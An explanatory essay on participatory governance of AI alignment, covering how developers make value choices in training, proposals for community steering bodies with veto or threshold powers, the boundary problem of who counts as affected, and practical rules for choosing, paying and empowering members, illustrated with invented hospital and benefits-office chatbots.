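# Participatory governance of AI alignment: community steering bodies, staged approval and independent audits with community representation

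## What is being governed, and what the proposals ask for

Proposals for participatory governance of AI alignment would give the people affected by an AI system enforceable rights over how its makers train it to behave, which tests it must pass and when it can go into use. Alignment means making an AI system behave as intended, which includes choosing whose intentions and values count. A handful of companies make that choice for the best-known systems. Several of them have asked members of the public for their views since 2023, but mostly as consultation, meaning the companies remained free to ignore the answers. Participation becomes enforceable when a contract, rule or law lets a community trigger some consequence if a company or city disregards its decision.

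Few AI developers have agreed to anything like this, so most of the evidence on how such rights work in practice comes from older cases, such as medical research, municipal welfare systems and city ordinances on police surveillance.

### The decisions inside alignment

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts out as a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of online writing, so it also reproduces abuse and falsehoods. Alignment is the work done after this initial training. Much of it is engineering, but at several points someone has to make a judgement about values.

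Developers set out how a model should behave in a document that some call a constitution and others a model specification. It covers, for example, when the model should refuse a request and how it should handle a political argument. The developer's own staff usually write it. Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that the companies therefore decide what counts as "harmful" and "helpful", and note that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has acknowledged its developers' "outsized role" in choosing the principles.

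The developer also picks example answers and adjusts the model to make each word in them more probable. This step teaches form more than judgement. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that the same procedure can teach a model to draft a helpful tutorial or a phishing email, depending on the examples.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer chooses the raters, directly or through a contractor, and decides what to tell them. According to Peter and Devlin, OpenAI's researchers wrote in their 2022 paper on the method that they had aligned their model to one specific reference group, and that it embodied the researchers' own preferences as well as those of the raters. A more varied set of raters helps less than one might expect, because raters under heavy workloads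 and strict quality checks tend to give the answer they think the client wants.

A second program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give every answer a score *r*, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater will prefer. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Suppose that 70 per cent of raters prefer A. The best-fitting gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, which pushes it towards A for every user. The 30 per cent who preferred B have only made the gap smaller, even if they all belong to one community and share a good reason.

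A developer that scores several qualities separately faces a version of the same problem, because it commonly adds the scores together as R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with weights it chooses. With equal weights, an answer that scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for privacy ties with one that scores 5 on both. Bao and colleagues want some constraints to be absolute, so that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a breach of privacy. This would prevent such trade-offs, but somebody would still have to decide which constraints are absolute.

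The developer also chooses the tests and the pass marks, and averaging the scores causes a similar problem. If a system always fails for a group that makes up 5 per cent of users but works perfectly for everyone else, its average score is still 95 per cent.

A developer and a deployer share the decision to release a model. The developer puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital or a city, uses it on or for people. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024), a study from an Indian legal think-tank and the technical institute IIT Madras, groups developers with deployers, and users with affected people. But anyone drafting a right to participate needs to treat developers and deployers separately. A hospital that buys a chatbot to sort patients by urgency did not write the model's rules or hire its raters. It controls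 which wards use the chatbot, which local tests to run first and when to switch it off. A patients' committee with rights against the hospital could stop the chatbot but could not change what the model had learned. Rights against the developer would cover training, but one developer may serve thousands of hospitals, whose patients will not all want the same thing.

### The package

Bao and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame and Emory University, focus mainly on what they call edge cases, meaning requests in which values conflict, legitimate groups disagree, or the model lacks information it needs to answer responsibly. Most of their remedies are technical, but a paragraph on governance in Section 5.4 of the paper's first version (February 2026) covers most of what proposals of this kind have asked for. They object that developers treat affected communities as sources of data and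 give them no authority.

Applied to the hospital, the package would work roughly as follows. A community steering body would have formal authority over what the testers look for and over deployment. It would be a standing, paid group of patients and others whose care the chatbot affects. Approval would come in stages, perhaps one ward, then one site, then every site, with each stage depending on evidence from the last. The developer and the hospital would have to produce transparency artefacts, which are documents and records that let outsiders examine the system. Auditors independent of both organisations would check the system, with community representatives taking part. Patients harmed by the chatbot would have redress, such as correction or compensation. Contracts or regulation would require all of this, so that none of it depended on the hospital's goodwill.

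The parts of these proposals depend on one another. A steering body needs documents to cast informed votes, and an audit report changes nothing unless someone has the authority to act on it.

How demanding the package is depends on small words, such as the "or" in the February text's phrase "staged approval or local oversight". Staged approval has decision points at which someone can withhold permission to go further, whereas a committee that meets twice a year to hear a presentation might count as local oversight.

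A later revision moved the paragraph to an appendix and changed authority over "deployment decisions" to authority over "deployment thresholds". It also listed procurement requirements, alongside contracts and regulation, as a place to write down the rights. On an ordinary reading, authority over thresholds is the smaller power. A body that sets a threshold states in advance that the chatbot may miss, for example, no more than one urgent case in 200, and somebody else then measures whether it complies. A body that decides on deployment can refuse a chatbot over a problem nobody thought to measure, even if it has passed every test. Deployers may still reasonably prefer thresholds, because they learn what they must achieve before they spend the money. Adding procurement is a clear improvement, since a public buyer can put conditions into a tender without waiting for a legislature.

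In the revised text, Bao and colleagues object that communities lack authority over how developers train, evaluate, deploy and audit systems, but they propose giving communities authority only over evaluation priorities and deployment thresholds. The developer would still control the model's rules, the choice of raters and the weights, unless a steering body could use its power over deployment to bargain for changes earlier in development.

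Bao and colleagues do not specify how people would join the steering body, how it would vote or what would happen if a deployer defied it, and they have not tested the package. In the experiment in their revised version, they gave four models 91 prompts, each with a hidden conflict, disagreement or ambiguity. Language models acting as judges rated only 13.7 per cent of the 364 answers as having handled the problem properly, or 27.2 per cent with partial successes included. The majority view of three human annotators agreed with these judges on 84 per cent of a sample of 50. The prompts were synthetic and deliberately hard, and the four models tested were older than those that helped to write the prompts. The result supports the diagnosis that ordinary tests miss something, but the experiment did not examine whether a steering body would catch it.

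### Where the ideas come from

The debate over consultation is much older than AI. Arnstein (1969), in *A ladder of citizen participation*, defined participation as "the redistribution of power that enables the have-not citizens" to take part in decisions from which the political and economic system had excluded them. The paper drew its examples from three American federal programmes, which were urban renewal, the anti-poverty programme and Model Cities. Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation; the next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism; and the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, are degrees of citizen power. Consultation, the form of participation that AI companies have mostly used, is the fourth rung and therefore counts as tokenism. Arnstein designed the ladder to be provocative,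 and it is more useful for identifying sham participation than for deciding which rung an institution such as a hospital needs.

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them. They placed the projects on a spectrum from consulting stakeholders to stakeholders owning the project. Most projects consulted people on particular details of a system and left the main design decisions to the researchers. Many interviewees had wanted more participation but were limited by time and money, and some projects used human or algorithmic proxies instead of the people concerned. Because these projects were all described as participatory by the researchers themselves, AI development at large probably gives the people affected even less say.

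Bao and colleagues cite the study by Delgado and colleagues when they call for a shift from consultation to enforceable participation. The study supports their criticism of consultation more than the remedy they propose. Delgado and colleagues do not rank the modes of participation from worst to best, as Peter and Devlin observe, or hold that a complete transfer of ownership should always be the goal.

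*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and three co-authors, distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or correct a model's answers already participate by supplying labour, often without recognition. Sloane and colleagues call it "participation-washing" to pass off such arrangements as inclusion. They insist that participation be recognised as work, which is one reason to pay the members of a steering body. Pay solves only that part of the problem, because a company can pay people properly for their advice and still discard it.

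Peter and Devlin apply the argument to alignment. They reviewed five projects that had gathered values or ratings from a wider public and found all five at the consultative end. One was Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, from which one publicly chosen principle reached later models. They argue that inclusion on a company's terms cannot dislodge the company's power. But they do not want communities to own everything, and they use two invented cases to explain why. For characters in a video game, they would let each community train and license its own portrayal and withdraw the licence if a storyline demeaned the community, because the communities do not need to agree with one another. For a chatbot that advises voters, they want parties, citizens and independent monitors to share in the design under some central authority, because a separate model for every party could leave voters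 in echo chambers.

Outside AI, some laws give communities a right of refusal. Jauhar and colleagues cite India's 2013 land acquisition act, which requires the consent of 80 per cent of affected families for certain acquisitions for private companies, and the consent of the village assembly for land in areas with special constitutional protection. Such a right is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its effects, unlike a field, have no boundary or list of owners.

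### How much power changes hands

"Community oversight" can describe a focus group or a body that can shut a system down. The Democracy Levels framework, from *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes such arrangements by how far control has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a company, to a democratic process. It is modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes in steps from the driver to the machine. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the invented hospital.

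| Level | What the democratic process does | The hospital's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing: the authority decides alone | Managers write the rules for its use |
| L1 | Informs the authority, when the authority chooses to ask | Managers ask a patients' panel for recommendations and take what they like |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default, unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance | The panel writes the rules, and managers can strike them out on grounds they announced beforehand |
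| L3 | Makes a binding decision, within the limits of law and feasibility | Managers must apply the panel's rules |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition arises, and binds | Every new version of the model goes to the panel |
| L5 | Also governs how and when such processes run, with checks and balances | The panel and other elected or randomly chosen bodies decide when to reopen the rules, and by what procedure |

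Meta, the owner of Facebook, has both an advisory panel and a body with something close to a veto. Its Community Forums bring together a representative group of people to discuss AI. Ovadya and colleagues place them at L1 because their conclusions only inform the company. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether an individual post stays up. Those rulings are at L4 because they are binding and a regular part of the system, but the Board's broader opinions on policy are not binding, so they are at L1. Meta did not design the Board to represent its users, so the forums have a better claim to speak for the public, even though the Board has more power.

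For that reason, Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately from its level. They ask whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can legally and technically bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. They warn against moving a poor process up the scale, because an organisation may then bind itself to a bad decision.

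Some critics expect such processes to slow AI development and favour undemocratic states. Ovadya and colleagues concede that democratic systems can be very slow and reply that investment in better methods would help, though this is largely a hope. Other critics would leave the matter to government regulation. Ovadya and colleagues answer that companies are closer to the facts, can act sooner than legislatures and operate across borders. This reply is stronger, but a company that gives power away voluntarily may later take it back.

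A community steering body whose only power is a veto doesn't fit neatly into any one level of the scale. At L2, the company holds the veto. A body that can block a deployment makes a binding decision, as at L3, or at L4 if every new version has to come before it. However, it does not write the rules, and the deployer still chooses what to put to the vote. The package in Bao and colleagues could fall at almost any level, depending on the drafting, because "formal authority" over deployment decisions suggests L3 or higher, while "local oversight" is compatible with L1.

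## Who counts as an affected community, and why it should have a say

When a steering body can block a hospital's chatbot, someone has to decide whom its members represent. An affected community is a group whose welfare, rights or livelihood a system materially changes, whether or not its members use the system. For a chatbot that sorts emergency patients by urgency, the affected communities include the patients, the nurses who used to do the sorting, and perhaps workers overseas whom a contractor paid to rate the model's answers. These groups have different claims to a say, because there are several reasons to give people one, and each reason favours different people and supports different powers.

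### Three grounds for a say

One reason to give affected people a say is legitimacy, the principle that people who have to live under a rule should share in making it. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard et al., 2025) rests part of its case on this principle, arguing that citizens should be able to deliberate on AI systems' aims and data because these systems now influence who gets a loan or a university place. The principle applies most clearly to people who cannot avoid a system, such as patients whose district has only one emergency department. It supports giving them an equal vote on the rules, even if they know nothing about software. But it gives no extra weight to those who suffer most, so a patient with a rare condition has one vote and will usually be outvoted.

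Another ground is knowledge, since members of a community notice harms that outsiders miss. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. A patients' organisation in a mostly Black community might ask Black midwives which errors would be dangerous in maternity care, and the software's makers might never have thought to test for them. Half a dozen midwives may be enough for this. But knowledge is a stronger reason to let a community set tests and report faults than to give it a veto. If a hospital could learn the same things from a good survey, it would have no further reason, on this ground, to share control.

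Some evidence suggests that a system improves when affected people help design it. Mushkani and colleagues describe WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff designed an algorithm for allocating donated food. In a test, the algorithm gave more priority than human allocators had to organisations serving poorer areas with less access to food. This evidence is limited because the test used past data, and the participants may have brought different priorities rather than better information.

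The remaining reason to give affected people a say is to protect them. A right guards people against those with power over them, and the people who need it most have much to lose and few other defences, such as a patient who speaks little of the hospital's language. This reason supports giving them powers to stop a system, appeal against its results or claim compensation. These powers have to bind other patients as well as managers, because a safeguard gives a minority little protection if a majority can vote it away.

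Mushkani and colleagues argue on a separate ground that communities should collectively own and manage the data companies use to build models, because ordinary people produce it. This argument would cover people who never encounter the chatbot, such as someone whose health forum posts were used to train it. But it is closer to a property claim, and a licence fee might settle it without giving anyone a say over emergency care.

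### The boundary problem

A group cannot vote on who gets to vote unless it already has a list of voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Suppose the hospital asks its 1,000 registered patients whether 400 unregistered neighbours should also have a say, and they vote against it by 600 to 400. If the neighbours had taken part and all voted for their own inclusion, the result would have been 800 to 600 in favour. Both votes would be fair to those who took part, but voting cannot show which electorate is the right one. Arrhenius, in *O problema da delimitação democrática reconsiderado*, makes the general point that a democratic method is not enough, because the group using it must also be the right group.

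Theorists have looked for a principle that would determine who counts as affected without a vote. The all-affected principle, the one closest to the ordinary meaning of "affected community", holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should take part in making it. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces the idea back at least to Roman private law and the Justinian Code.

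The principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it has well-known counterexamples. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, points out that a rejected suitor is deeply affected by someone's choice of whom to marry, and a job candidate by a hiring decision, but neither should get a vote. Defenders reply that the principle applies only within the limits of other people's rights, including a university's right to choose its staff. Valentini answers that this does not settle whether a whole department or a small committee should do the hiring, when either can be reasonable.

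The principle is also hard to apply in the hospital because who is affected depends on what the hospital decides. Rejecting the chatbot would change little for anyone, but accepting it may change waiting times across the district. To be safe, the hospital would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean almost anyone.

The narrower all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a decision binds, either because someone will force them to comply or because it commands them. Valentini objects that a householder may keep an intruder out without consulting him, and that a teacher may set an exam without her pupils' votes. In the hospital example, the principle, read strictly, gives a vote to a nurse whose manager orders her to follow the chatbot's ranking, because she is under a command. Oddly, it gives no vote to a patient whom the chatbot sends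 to the back of the queue, because the patient is free to leave, even if the next hospital is an hour away.

Valentini concludes that no general principle can settle who should have a say, because the answer depends on the purpose of the practice, what people could legitimately expect, and what is feasible. As an Italian citizen living in Britain in 2016, Valentini could vote neither in the Brexit referendum nor in the American presidential election. The American result seemed likely to matter more, but exclusion from the British vote felt more unfair. Britain could easily have included long-term residents from the European Union, and they had moved there on terms that the referendum put at risk. Patients who have relied for years on a hospital where nurses do the sorting could make a similar complaint if managers changed the arrangement without giving them a say, but a tourist with a broken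 ankle could not.

Valentini also separates who should decide from how they should decide. Decision-makers should often take people's interests into account without giving them a vote. This is a problem for anyone who wants enforceable participation, because a conscientious committee of doctors could weigh patients' interests without including any patients. The best answers come from the other two grounds, which are that the doctors may not know what the patients know and that nobody can guarantee the committee will stay conscientious.

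It is easier to identify who is affected when the decision is specific. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that theorists have concentrated too much on who belongs to the deciding body, and that they should settle this together with where and to whom its decisions apply and which issues it may decide. Almost everyone has an interest in whether hospitals should use AI, but far fewer people have an interest in whether a particular chatbot may rank the people who walk into a particular emergency department. Somebody still has to write the first list of members, but the rules can let anyone it omits appeal to a body that the hospital does not control.

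### One triage model, five groups

The table applies the grounds and principles to the invented hospital.

| Group | Does the hospital's decision bind them? | What is at stake | What they may know | Powers this supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | In practice, if there is no other hospital nearby | Waiting time, and sometimes survival | How they describe symptoms that the chatbot misreads | A vote on the rules, an appeal to a nurse, compensation |
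| People who do not use the chatbot | In practice, since they wait in the same queue | Losing their place to people who do use it | Why some people cannot or will not use it | A guaranteed route to care without it |
| Nurses | Yes, if managers order them to follow it | Workload, jobs and professional liability | When the ranking does not fit the patient in front of them | Authority to override it, a say in the tests |
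| Data workers | No, though their contractor's instructions do | Pay, and exposure to distressing material | How rushed or unclear the rating was | Labour rights against the developer or contractor, a way to report faults |
| People abroad who use the same base model | No | Nothing in the hospital's choice, but a great deal in the developer's | How the model handles their language and conditions | A say with the developer or their own hospital |

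People who do not use the chatbot are the easiest to miss, because a hospital that recruits its steering body through the chatbot will never reach them. Nurses probably know most about how triage goes wrong, but their jobs may depend on the outcome, so they could oppose a chatbot that would be good for patients. That is a reason to give them more influence over the tests than over the final vote. Data workers have no obvious claim to a vote on emergency care in a city they have never visited. Their complaint is against the companies that employ them, and a seat on the hospital's steering body would not resolve it.

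A change that one community wins can cause problems for people in other countries. For example, the hospital's patients might persuade the developer to make the base model tell everyone with chest pain to go to an emergency department at once. This may be good advice in a city, but a user in a country where the nearest hospital is a day's journey away might need help deciding whether to travel at all, and would have had no say in the change.

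### A general-purpose model has no single community

The example raises the scale objection. A foundation model, or base model, is a general model that other organisations adapt, so one model may underlie a triage chatbot, a bank's fraud checks and a newspaper's search tool. No single community corresponds to all these uses. Even a fair vote among users would give the hospital's patients little influence. If 100 million people used the model and each had one vote, 50,000 patients would have 0.05 per cent of the votes.

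Suresh and colleagues reviewed the main ways developers take outside input: paid ratings of answers, public rule-writing, red teaming (in which outsiders try to make a model fail) and projects with particular groups, such as maternal-health workers. As in the projects Peter and Devlin reviewed, participants usually had little power over the model. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and attribute it partly to corporate control. Companies answer to their shareholders, have often denied liability for what others do with their products, and risk public criticism when they work with advocacy groups.

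But a change of ownership would not remove the ceiling. A government or an open-source project would also be building one model for everybody, and participation works best when people can judge something concrete. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a schoolteacher, who could be asked whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions, or asked what could go wrong with an AI tutor in their own classroom. The teacher knows far more than any developer about the second question.

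Searching for universal rules also tends to filter out disagreement. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles, then kept those with wide support and dropped the divisive ones. Suresh and colleagues mention one of the dropped principles, on whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first. Minority communities most need a say on contested questions like this.

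They propose moving most participation closer to where AI is used, and describe three layers. The "foundation" is the base model. The "subfloor" is shared infrastructure for one field, such as clinical care, and might include adapted models, data, audits and rules. Non-profit organisations, local governments or unions would own it. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place.

In their healthcare example, patients' organisations from several communities pool recordings of different accents and dialects at the subfloor. They use these recordings to adapt a shared transcription model and to design continuing audits of the risks each community has identified. A clinic then consults its patients and staff about whether to use the tool and, if it goes ahead, tests the tool on its own population. The clinic does not have to collect recordings of rare dialects itself, and its patients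 can still refuse the tool. For triage, a national network of emergency patients and nurses might maintain the shared tests, while each hospital's steering body decides on local use.

This is a good answer for decisions that can wait until a model reaches a hospital. But Suresh and colleagues present their case studies as hypothetical, and the developer would still control the base model's data, raters and rules, and whether to build it at all. An adapted model also inherits biases from the base model. If the base model was trained on very little data in a language, local people could vote to reject the resulting chatbot, but they would still lack the data needed to improve it.

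These choices do not affect all communities equally. AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), a commentary by Taiwan's former digital minister, reproduces research finding that GPT's answers to questions about values matched people's answers less closely in countries culturally more distant from the United States. Communities in those countries would therefore have more to correct at the upper layers, and may have less money to do it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment always raises the question of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Layers closer to use let each community answer this for its own tool, but they do not settle who bears the cost of choices made in the layers underneath.

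A well-organised subfloor could put pressure on the foundation. In another of their cases, Suresh and colleagues imagine publishers and writers using a media union to demand that developers pay for their work or remove it from training data. This is plausible because publishers hold the copyright to material developers want. Patients have no similar leverage unless enough hospitals agree to buy only models that meet the patients' conditions.

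Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. If a patient dies after the chatbot ranks her too low, the hospital can blame the shared model, whose owners can blame the base model. Suresh and colleagues compare the arrangement to an app store and its developers, and concede that nobody has worked out who should be liable. They also have no rule for where one subfloor ends and another begins, so the boundary problem recurs for subfloors. A subfloor for the whole English language, for example, could be nearly as centralised as the company that provides the base model.

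### The case against

Critics and supporters of "democratising AI" often mean different things by it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people help build it, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about it. These goals can conflict. For example, the public might decide to keep a drug-discovery model restricted because it could also help someone design toxins, which would make governance more democratic but reduce access. Releasing a model openly lets many more people build on it, but makes it very hard for any community to withdraw it later. Meta tried to limit its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, but copies were circulating publicly within about a week of release.

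*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) raises five objections to broad and direct participation in decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that the call for participation has weak foundations, because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy. He also argues that participation duplicates existing institutions, causes further injustices by using up resources, is morally short-sighted and creates new oversights, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call for it.

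These objections are formidable in the hospital's case. Residents already elect a legislature, which makes the law on medical safety, discrimination and negligence, and pays regulators to enforce it. The legislature answers to everyone, including taxpayers and people who may need the hospital next year. A steering body of 15 patients answers to almost nobody, so if it blocks a chatbot that would have found urgent cases sooner, the people harmed by the delay cannot vote its members out. Those with time to attend its meetings will probably be healthier and better off than the average patient, and their pay comes from a budget that could have hired another nurse. On this view, patients with a grievance need a better regulator, and a new committee would only distract from creating one.

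Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of asking more people to take part directly. This may be closer to a steering body than the title of his paper suggests. A legislature could, for example, require every large hospital to have a patients' panel with a limited veto. The panel's authority would then come from elected representatives, who could also take it away.

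Legislatures are least representative of affected people who live outside the country. Data workers in Kenya and patients in Peru have no vote in the United States, where several of the largest developers are based. Legislatures also represent small groups at home poorly, since a general election doesn't let them vote on how a chatbot handles one dialect. The objection that community bodies would duplicate existing oversight is stronger for hospitals, which already have regulators and often ethics committees, than for developers, whose decisions about a model's rules and raters face far less public scrutiny.

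Public deliberation can also support a legislature rather than compete with it. In 2024 Taiwan faced a flood of scam advertisements made with AI. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, the government sent 200,000 random text messages asking people what to do, and 447 citizens who mirrored the population deliberated in groups of ten. The commentary reports that parliament unanimously supported new laws within months and that the advertisements were gone by 2025. It was written by someone who helped run the process, and it gives no figures for the decline. Because the citizens had no veto, the case is evidence for well-organised consultation that a parliament acts on, but provides little evidence about whether a steering body needs binding powers.

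The objection that participation takes too much time and money is harder to answer. Suresh and colleagues accept that it takes time and energy from people who may already be short of both. Paying participants helps them but makes the process more expensive, and a hospital with 50 AI tools cannot run a separate steering body for each. It could reserve steering bodies for tools that might seriously harm someone, and share the testing with other hospitals.

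In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight "traps", arguments against democratisation that seem plausible at first but turn out to be misconceptions. Advocates who refute these arguments must still show what people are entitled to.

Mushkani and colleagues attempt this with their "Right to AI", adapted from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape their city together instead of leaving it to planners and markets. They call the Right to AI a "power right". In legal theory, a claim obliges someone else to do something, as a right to an explanation obliges a hospital to explain a decision. A power lets its holder change what other people may or must do, as an owner does by selling a house. A community with a power right could change the chatbot's objectives or the level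 of risk the hospital may accept. A right to information or redress would only help its members understand or repair what others had decided.

One proposal describes four tiers of participation, in which people are consumers, contributors to company-led processes, subjects of government regulation, or in control themselves. Experts would still have a role under citizen control. In medicine and aviation, communities might set the values and objectives while specialists set the technical parameters. The proposal includes mediation and national standards as safeguards because local bodies may lack expertise, fragment the rules or act on local prejudice.

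The idea answers the protection ground well, because a company cannot withdraw a genuine right when it becomes inconvenient. But the paper's means of securing the right are much more modest than the right itself. Its local AI councils would start with advisory roles and might gain authority over time, so at first they would have no power in the legal sense. A right that belongs to every affected individual and community also raises the boundary problem.

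*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on Montréal, avoids part of this difficulty by applying the right only to AI that shapes public space and assigning the corresponding duties to the city. A city has borders, residents and an elected council, so there is a provisional list of members and a body they can hold responsible. The thesis lists minimum entitlements, including notice, participation with real power, understandable documents and a way to contest decisions.

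Its experiments also show that people who live in the same place do not necessarily agree. Residents who rated pictures of streets agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive, and discussion narrowed but did not remove their differences on some criteria. Mushkani also worked with 30 community organisations for two years to collect preferences about images of public spaces, and used these preferences to adjust an image generator. At a workshop, residents compared the adjusted model's pictures with those of the original. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. The adjusted model was clearly favoured when residents had a preference, but more than half of the judgements were neutral and so gave the city no direction.

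## Community steering bodies: members, powers and decision rules

Bao and colleagues leave the detailed rules of a community steering body to whoever sets one up, and those rules determine whether the body can protect anybody. Suppose a city's benefits office wants to use a chatbot to help people claim housing benefit. In trials, the chatbot gives wrong advice to 3 per cent of English speakers and 18 per cent of Somali speakers, who make up 5 per cent of claimants. The steering body has nine members, all claimants, two of whom speak Somali.

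### Choosing the members

Electing the members would give them a mandate that managers could not easily ignore, and would let claimants replace anyone who served them badly. But turnout for a minor committee is likely to be low, which would help organised factions, and a citywide ballot would probably leave Somali speakers without a seat.

Organisations could nominate members instead. The *By Laws* of the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, let each group on its board decide how to choose its own representatives. A tenants' union and a Somali community centre could likewise choose representatives for the benefits office's steering body, and their nominees would have experience and colleagues to help them. However, an organisation that depends on the city for grants may send someone unlikely to challenge it, and professionals may take the places of the people they serve.

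*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes such a substitution in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a tool to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county called community engagement a priority and counted six meetings about the project. Its process evaluation listed agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as stakeholders. Families whose data went into the tool did not appear as participants in any document that Pandey and Saxena examined.

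A lottery makes it harder for the city or a faction to pack the body. It could also reduce bias in who takes part, a problem that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports from OpenAI-funded experiments in public input. But a small random draw can easily miss a minority. If 5 per cent of claimants spoke Somali and the city drew nine names from all claimants, there would be a 63 per cent probability (0.95⁹) that none of the nine spoke it. People can also decline. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents consider a public question, typically send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations to fill 30 to 200 places, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026).

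The benefits office has a list of claimants, so a lottery with two seats reserved for Somali speakers is probably its best option. The lottery would still miss people who gave up before making a claim, so the community centre could nominate someone to speak for them. A community with no membership list, such as people whose online posts a developer used for training, would have to rely more on nomination.

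None of these methods rules out capture, meaning control of the body by the organisation it oversees or by an unrepresentative faction. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes committees that could veto military uses of research. Capture is an especially serious danger for these committees, because governments have used national security as an excuse to suppress inconvenient findings. The proposed safeguards include narrow powers, written grounds for a veto, mixed membership, published decisions and appeals. The paper also argues that an imperfect check is better than none. This argument is weaker in a city with an elected council and courts, where some oversight would exist without a steering body. The safeguards would still be useful there, because a faction gains less from capturing a body that can act only on published grounds.

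### What members need to do the job

Board members of the Global Fund serve for two years. Short terms give a deployer less time to win members over, but members may leave just as they have learned to read a test report. With three-year terms and three members replaced each year, six of the nine would always have some experience. The two Somali-speaking members' terms should end in different years.

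Unpaid service favours people with spare time and money. At ten hours a month each, the nine members would contribute 1,080 hours a year. They may also need interpreters, travel money and childcare. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a commentary published on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that travel, translation and compensation for community governance in Malawi cost more than typical AI development budgets allow.

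Paying members doesn't remove the whole burden of taking part. Tawana Petty, who campaigned for years against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly asking people to testify without giving them a substantive answer is itself harmful because it wears down their ability to take part in politics. They base this on theory and public statements, not interviews with participants, so it remains a plausible hypothesis. If they are right, a committee that nobody listens to could harm its members even if it pays them well.

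Pay can also make members dependent on the organisation they oversee. The city should pay members the same fee however they vote, preferably from a budget the benefits office does not control. It should also make sure the fee does not count as income that would reduce members' own benefits.

Claimants don't need to know how a language model works to recognise that a wrong answer could leave a family unable to pay its rent, though critics may object that they lack the expertise to judge software. Training can teach them what an error rate means and which questions to ask, although whoever chooses the trainers can influence the conclusions. The members will also need an analyst to rerun the tests and check the figure of 18 per cent. They should hire the analyst themselves, because a consultant chosen by the benefits office will depend on that office for the next contract. Even then, the members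 may get used to approving whatever the analyst drafts.

The analyst can do little without documents. Oakland's privacy commission, which reviews police surveillance technology, had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding papers the commission had requested. The rules could treat a proposal as incomplete until all the documents arrive, so that managers who withhold them delay their own project. Managers could also send 2,000 pages the night before a meeting, so members need a short summary and time to read it. Some material will be confidential. If every member signs a secrecy agreement, none can consult other claimants, so it may be better for the analyst alone to see trade secrets and report the conclusions publicly.

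Control of the agenda also matters, because if only managers can add items, they may sign a contract first and then consult members only on details such as the chatbot's welcome message. In a sample charter for a university committee, Sahoo and colleagues let any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative start a case, which the committee must decide within 30 days. This rule would let a Somali-speaking claimant bring a complaint directly, but a faction could also use it to keep reopening a vote it had lost. Requiring new evidence for a repeat case would prevent most of this.

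A steering body also needs a rule for removing members who stop attending or take money from the chatbot's supplier. The city could misuse this rule to remove members who vote against it, so the charter should list the permitted grounds, exclude a member's votes from them, and leave the decision to someone independent of the benefits office. A citywide recall vote would let English speakers unseat the two Somali-speaking members, so only the claimants a seat represents should be able to recall its holder. Sahoo and colleagues also want legal protection against retaliation. Claimants especially need this because they depend on the office they oversee for money to pay their rent.

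### Four powers and one faulty chatbot

A steering body that can only advise can recommend that the benefits office delay the Somali version. The managers may well agree, since they may not have known about the errors and don't want to give people bad advice. But if a delay would be expensive or embarrass a politician, they can launch anyway. The objection that participation is tokenism applies most clearly here, because the city can still announce that it consulted Somali speakers.

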